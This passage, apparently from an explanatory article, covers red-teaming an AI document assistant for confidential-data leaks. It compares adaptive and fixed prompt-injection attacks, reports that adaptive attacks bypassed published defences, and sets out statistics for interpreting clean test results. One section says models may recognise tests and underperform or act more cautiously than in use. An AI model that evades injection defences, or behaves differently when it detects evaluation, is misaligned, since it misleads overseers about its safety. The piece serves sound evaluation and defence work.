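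On average, the two kinds of attack succeeded about equally often without a defence, even though the adaptive ones were tested on more vulnerable cases. The defences reduced the success of fixed attacks by about 60%, but that of adaptive attacks by only about 25%. This suggests that adaptive attacks are mainly better at getting around defences. The clearest example is PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions. It cut the average success of fixed attacks to 3.3%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 33.8% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence.

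The difference was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, where the average for the most effective attacks rose by 11.5 percentage points. It also depended on the defence. On Qwen3-4B, the figure for the most effective attack against a defence that surrounds retrieved text with reminders rose only from 25.5% to 27.5%.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for a wider range of defences. Adaptive attacks bypassed 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

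### Whether longer campaigns explain the difference

Gwerder, by contrast, found no overall advantage for adaptive attacks in short exchanges with a document assistant. The exchanges may have been too short. In Deep and colleagues' experiment, no defence had failed completely after 25 rounds.

But a longer campaign also means more attempts, and a message that fails once may succeed if sent again unchanged. To measure the effect of adapting, a tester has to give fixed attacks the same number of attempts.

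*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) did this with 96 cases in which an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model, read planted text in business software. A single attempt succeeded in 55.2% of cases. Sending the same attack up to three times raised this to 68.8%, and revising the attack after each failure raised it to 77.1%. Retrying therefore added more than adapting did. Adapting added 8.3 percentage points, or eight cases, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to +21 points. Three attempts may be too few for adapting to matter, which is compatible with Gwerder's result.

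More attempts don't help much if the attacker has no new kinds of attack to try. Dingeto and Leeney observed that when an agent consistently refused to take any action, their program mostly reworded the same attack. A campaign ten times as long might only have produced more rewordings.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five conversational attack methods and found that their ranking changed when all had the same limits on turns and retries. They conclude that a success rate partly measures how much searching the attacker was allowed to do. Repeated random attempts based on one fixed strategy could do about as well as methods that invent new strategies, so some of the success credited to adaptive attackers may come from repeated attempts.

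The length of each conversation matters too. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that attacks spread over more turns succeeded more often. Every attack in Deep and colleagues' campaigns was a single message, so even 500 rounds couldn't have uncovered a leak that depends on combining answers, like the two pay totals that together reveal an engineer's salary.

Campaign length probably explains part of the difference between Gwerder's result and the others. The defences may also explain some of it, since feedback added almost nothing on GPT-5.2 until the detector made the old record unreliable. Settling the question would require testing both kinds of attack on the same document assistant, with equal numbers of attempts and several campaign lengths, which none of these studies did.

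### Using both kinds and stating the budget

Even a strong adaptive attacker can leave parts of a system untested. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compared each new attack with the most similar one from the previous round. In one set of early rounds, that earlier attack had succeeded 13.4% of the time, more than the 9.3% expected by chance. Attacks close to past successes worked more often, so staying near them is sensible. But if Calder's attacker finds a way into the salary review early, it may spend the rest of the campaign there and hardly try the acquisition memo.

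A fixed suite can cover every role and document every time it runs. Calder should run this suite after every change, and run adaptive campaigns before launch and after major changes. Developers may tune the assistant to tests they know, so some tests should stay hidden from them. Dingeto and Leeney hold back about 20% of their scenarios and replace those with each major version of their benchmark.

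The attack budget is the limit on an attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts per case. *RATION*, for instance, states that its adaptive attacks could run the agent up to 200 times per task. Attackers differ in how well they use their attempts. In He and colleagues' tests of the undefended Qwen3-4B, an attack limited to 200 queries per case succeeded 57.5% of the time, while another limited to 260 succeeded 35% of the time. A report should therefore also name the attacker and its model, and give the length of the conversations, the number of separate campaigns and the rule for stopping.

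Calder might report that it found no leaks in 300 fixed tests, each run three times, or in three adaptive campaigns, one for each role, of 1,000 single messages each. Readers can then see that the adaptive campaigns didn't include longer conversations.

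## What a failure rate or a clean result supports

Suppose one of Calder's 300 fixed tests finds a leak. An employee asks about pay in the design office, and the answer includes the invented engineer's salary. The testers send the same question ten more times, and three of the answers include the salary. Since the engineer exists only in the salary review, the assistant can evidently leak the review to an employee, and clean results on other questions don't change that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof". The paper's criticisms of success rates don't apply to a single confirmed example.

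The proof holds for the configuration that Calder tested, meaning the model, instructions, documents, permissions and filters in place that day. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much the configuration can matter. SecureBio tested variants of one underlying model with different safeguards. An early variant with OpenAI's separate classifiers off rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse, while variants with the full production safeguards refused them throughout.

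Calder can't tell from the leak how often leaks happen. One failure in 300 independent tests is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. The rate of three leaks in ten repeats applies to one question, which the testers repeated only because it had already produced a leak. The testers can't identify the cause from the answer either, so they still need the logs to find out whether a label was wrong or a filter was missing.

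An unconfirmed flag proves much less. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail by 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report a failure in a system incapable of one. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, 300 tests of a perfectly safe assistant will produce at least one flag 99.8% of the time. In that case ε is close to 1, so a flag somewhere in the run is almost no evidence that the assistant can fail. A canary that appears again when testers repeat the question is strong evidence, because ε is close to zero.

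### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate of 10% describes one set of attacks. To conclude that the assistant is safer than one with a rate of 20% is also to make a claim about attacks that nobody has run. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what attackers try to obtain and how often they try for each thing. It also depends on the test conditions, including the attackers' access, their number of attempts and the assistant's settings, and on what counts as a failure. If two tests differ in any of these, their rates may estimate different probabilities.

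According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). They give the medical analogy that nobody would compare the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the old one, however large the trial.

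Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack, which varies the settings a model uses to choose its words, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new attack collected 392 responses to each request and used a program to pick the most promising one, while the established method collected only one.

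### Counting the best of several attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that works 1% of the time will therefore work at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

Suppose Calder has 100 leak questions and two versions of its assistant. In version A, each question produces a leak 2% of the time. In version B, two questions produce a leak every time and the other 98 never do.

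| Version | One attempt per question | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The versions look equally safe with one attempt per question, but A looks 32 times worse with 50. The first comparison is correct for an employee who picks a question at random and asks it once, because either version is equally likely to leak. The second is correct for a persistent attacker, who could eventually get an answer to any of the 100 questions from A but to only two from B. Calder could also repair B more easily, because the testers would know which two questions to look at.

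Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the Llama 2 experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, made some requests less likely to succeed but gave more requests at least a small chance of success, so the best-of-49 rate rose.

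The researchers also sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to Llama 2 7B. They sent each one 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods with about 50 tries each, the best method scored 88% on this model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, and the model dates from 2023, so the exact gap means little. But before a company pays for an elaborate attack tool, it should compare the tool with sending plain requests 50 times each.

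Some of the 160 requests were also poor tests. The requests were supposed to break AI providers' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the category of forbidden political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two clearly didn't break it. A model that answered all ten would have a 100% failure rate even though it might have broken the policy only once. Calder would make the same mistake if it counted the handbook's dress code as a secret. Judges can also distort a comparison. In one example, two equally vulnerable systems score 46% and 60% because the judge, though 80% accurate on both, makes different mistakes on each.

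Readers also need to know what a rate is a share of. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an old model, which reports a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. That share is more relevant than the share of prompts because users receive individual responses. Calder runs each of its 300 tests three times, so it should likewise say whether its leak rate is a share of questions or of answers.

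Comparing two rates takes a lot of testing, even when they are well matched. Kaur calculates that Calder would need about 3,700 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the leak rate from 1% to 0.5%. Showing that one version's rate is probably below 1% takes only about 300 tests.

### No leaks in 300 tests

If n independent tests each have a probability p of producing a leak, the chance of a clean result is

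P(no leaks) = (1 − p)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the leak rate:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For Calder's 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. The true rate could be higher, but then a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

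| True leak rate | Chance of no leaks in 300 tests |
|---|---|
| 5% | less than 1 in a million |
| 1% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

An assistant that leaks once in 1,000 such tests would pass about three times out of four. If Calder's staff sent it 2,000 similar questions a week, it would leak about twice a week. Calder would need 2,995 tests to cut the assistant's chance of passing to 5%.

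Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible failure rates, one unacceptable and one acceptable:

Λ = [(1 − p_bad) / (1 − p_ok)]^n

A clean result multiplies the odds of the bad rate by the likelihood ratio, Λ. Suppose Calder initially thinks leak rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. After 300 clean tests, Λ is 0.22 and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 18%. If the possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.86 and the probability falls only to 46%. The bad rate is twice the good one in both cases, but 300 clean tests are much less surprising when failures are rare.

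How much evidence Calder needs depends on how harmful a wrong decision would be. By Kaur's rule, if launching an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Λ has to be 0.01 or lower. That requires 915 clean tests to choose between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 9,204 to choose between 0.1% and 0.05%.

### Twelve templates with 25 versions each

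These calculations assume independent tests, but programs often generate tests by rewording a few templates. If Calder's 300 tests are 25 versions of each of 12 questions, an assistant that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. A standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 300 tests provide about as much information as 88 independent tests (300 / 3.4).

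Putting 88 into the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.4%, but this is only a rough guide, and Kaur warns against using the reduced number in an exact bound. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. With the same correlation, it gives Calder an upper bound of about 2%, twice the bound for independent tests. Under this model, an assistant with an average leak rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass about 86% of the time, compared with 74% if the tests were independent. In the extreme case, where all 25 versions of a template always pass or fail together, Calder has effectively run 12 tests and the bound is 22%.

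Calder can't estimate the correlation between results from versions of the same template using a clean run, because every result is the same. Calder could estimate it by running the tests on a copy with some protections off, so that some tests would fail, though the correlation might be different with the protections on. Using more templates with fewer versions of each would make the assumed correlation matter less.

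### Why a campaign is one trial

The messages in an adaptive campaign are far from independent, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many messages it contains. For another trial, testers have to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over.

Calder's three clean campaigns of 1,000 messages each therefore count as three trials. The 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would find a leak is 63%. Treating the messages as 3,000 separate trials would lower that bound to 0.1%. Calder ran only one campaign per role, so the bound for each role is 95%.

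Even one trial can be good evidence if the attacker nearly always finds a leak when there is one. Let q_bad be the chance that a campaign finds a leak in a vulnerable assistant, and q_ok the chance that it reports one in an acceptable assistant. A clean campaign multiplies the odds that the assistant is vulnerable by (1 − q_bad) / (1 − q_ok). Kaur gives illustrative values.

| q_bad | q_ok | Odds of vulnerability after one clean campaign |
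|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | one ninth of what they were |
| 90% | 85% | two thirds of what they were |
| 90% | 90% | unchanged |

A set of fixed prompts would need about 4,400 clean tests to match the clean campaign in the top row if the rates were 0.1% and 0.05%.

Calder can estimate q_bad with a positive control, a system that testers know to be vulnerable. For example, it could switch off the permission filter in a test copy and run ten separate campaigns against it. If nine of them extract the salary review, the estimate is 90%, although with only ten runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55% to nearly 100%. If only one succeeds, a clean campaign against the real assistant is weak evidence that the assistant is safe, because the attacker would probably have missed a leak. The configuration without defences served as a positive control in Deep and colleagues' experiment.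 According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests break them.

The planted fault should be about as hard to find as the faults Calder worries about. A missing filter exposes everything at once, so a campaign that finds it might still miss a single mislabelled page.

In the bottom row of the table, the procedure breaks acceptable and vulnerable systems equally often. For example, a tester who logs in with an HR officer's stolen password can get a summary of the salary review from any working assistant. This shows what a stolen password allows, but it doesn't help Calder decide whether its assistant is well built. A high success rate is therefore a poor reason to choose an attack tool unless the tool succeeds much less often against acceptable systems.

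### From "passed the suite" to "safe in use"

Calder's managers will probably want to conclude from a clean run that the assistant is safe to use. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The suite recorded no failures.
2. The suite would have recorded failures if they had occurred.
3. It included enough independent tests to rule out an unacceptable failure rate on questions of this kind.
4. Its questions represent those that users and attackers will send.
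5. The assistant in use has the same documents, permissions, model and settings as the one tested.
6. The assistant behaves in the same way during a test as in use.

The report of the run establishes the first premise, and sending known leaks through the suite supports the second. The calculations above show what the third requires. Running more tests of the same kind can help with the third premise but not with the other three.

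A clean result can be worthless if the test questions don't represent real use. Suppose the assistant names the company Calder hopes to buy whenever someone asks who owns a certain supplier, and the test suite doesn't include that question. Calder could run 300,000 clean tests without learning anything about this leak, and staff might ask about the supplier every day. Kaur makes the general argument that, without some assumption linking test questions to real ones, a clean result sets no limit on the failure rate in use.

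Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. However, the messages came from ordinary use, and Kaur notes that the test prompts might be much closer to what attackers send. No large public collection of real attacks exists to settle this. Calder can compare its suite with the everyday questions in its own logs, but it will have to use judgement about how closely the suite resembles real attacks.

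A model may have learned to refuse a particular phrasing without getting better at protecting the information. Kaur recommends reporting whether results hold across different wordings and how well types of attack not in the suite work.

### What to test again after a change

The assistant in use may no longer match the one tested once someone uploads another document. In *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, Kota (2026) recommends keeping a harmless canary test and rerunning it after any change to the model, the search index, the way documents enter it, the access rules or the display of answers and citations. Kota also recommends that each test record list the versions it applies to and the changes that require a rerun. A record for Calder might look like this.

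| Change | Earlier results now in doubt |
|---|---|
| New language model | Leaks, responses to false claims about roles, and handling of conflicting documents |
| New or edited document | Any test whose question might now retrieve it |
| New role or permission | Bypassed access and over-refusal |
| New embedding model, chunk size or reranker | Every test that depends on which passages the retriever returns |
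| New display of sources | Leaks through titles and links |

Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of the respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year while keeping the surrounding application. In 45% of those cases, the company had to rework the application after performance fell, or went back to the old model. The survey covered performance in general, so it doesn't show how often a new model leaks more, but it gives Calder good reason not to assume that a newer model will behave like the one it tested.

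Ten clean weekly runs don't count as 3,000 independent tests, because they repeat the same 300 questions and the assistant may have changed between runs. Repeated runs can also lead testers to blame a harmless change for a leak. If the assistant leaks at random in 1 of every 1,000 tests, ten runs of 300 have a 95% chance of showing at least one leak even if nothing has changed. A leak that first appears in week seven may therefore be unrelated to the model Calder installed in week six. The testers can check by sending the same question many times to both the old and new versions.

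### When a model recognises a test

Kaur warns that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour, but if it is more careful during tests, a clean result will make the assistant look safer than it is. Calder's suite contains many clues that it is a test, such as random strings in documents and a long series of questions about one engineer's pay.

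If the model behaves cautiously whenever it detects a test, all 300 passes have the same cause, and another 3,000 would add almost no evidence. Kaur notes that a positive control can mislead in the same way. A campaign may break the known-vulnerable system easily because that system doesn't recognise the test, which would make the campaign look better at finding leaks than it is against the real target.

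The error could also go the other way, since a model that thinks a salary is fictional might be more willing to reveal it. Calder can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic documents and mixing in questions from its logs. OpenAI has tried something similar. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

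Some of Calder's evidence doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. A permission filter can't detect a test, so if the log shows that the filter removed every forbidden passage, that result holds whether or not the model detected the test. This assumes that the model doesn't write its own search requests.

### Systems that passed and later failed

VentureBeat's surveys suggest that passing tests often doesn't mean a system will work safely in practice. Kota reports that in repeated surveys, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before release had, within the past year, released an AI agent or feature that passed internal tests and later failed in use. According to a summary republished by Machine Learning Times, respondents' most common complaint about evaluations was that they don't match real-world outcomes, which is the problem with the fourth premise.

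The figures vary more than that range implies. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 61% of August respondents whose companies test before release had seen at least one failure that affected customers. Kota reports that 42% of October respondents said failures had slipped past testing, and that only about half of those failures reached customers. If that means about 21% of companies, the rate fell by two thirds in two months. That is hard to believe because the August question covered a whole year, so differences in the respondents or the wording probably explain much of the fall. Plumb notes that the July and August surveys used separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, with 140 respondents in August.

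The surveys also count companies rather than systems, and a company that releases many systems has more chances to see one fail. If each company released ten systems, and each system had a 6.7% chance of failing after it passed, about half the companies would report a failure even though more than 93% of the systems worked. The survey reports omit how many systems each company released, how thorough the tests were and how many of the failures were leaks. They support the claim that a system can pass internal tests and still fail, but they can't be used to estimate how likely Calder's own assistant is to fail.

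### Common failures and rare ones

Kaur wrote partly to answer critics who conclude that safety tests are close to worthless, and the answer is convincing for common failures. If an assistant leaks in 5% of tests, 59 independent tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one leak, and 300 are almost certain to. Many serious faults cause common failures. For example, if Calder failed to filter its searches, direct questions about pay would probably expose the problem within a dozen tests.

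Kaur goes further and argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. In 520 tests meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the lower rate. At a rate of 1%, 520 tests should produce about five failures, so a single failure also suggests the lower rate, although Calder would still have to fix the leak.

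When failures are very rare, running more tests eventually stops being a practical way to measure them. Suppose testers want to know whether the failure rate is one figure or half that figure. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean tests wouldn't halve its odds relative to the lower one. Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence in such cases. Calder could run a script that compares the label on every chunk with the access table, or remove the acquisition memo from the knowledge base.

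Calder can also look for a more common event that comes before the leak. Suppose a forbidden passage reaches the model in 5% of tests, and the model reveals it in 2% of those cases. The leak rate is then 1 in 1,000, and 300 tests will probably show no leaks. But Calder should find about 15 forbidden passages in the retrieval log, and the chance of finding none is less than one in a million.
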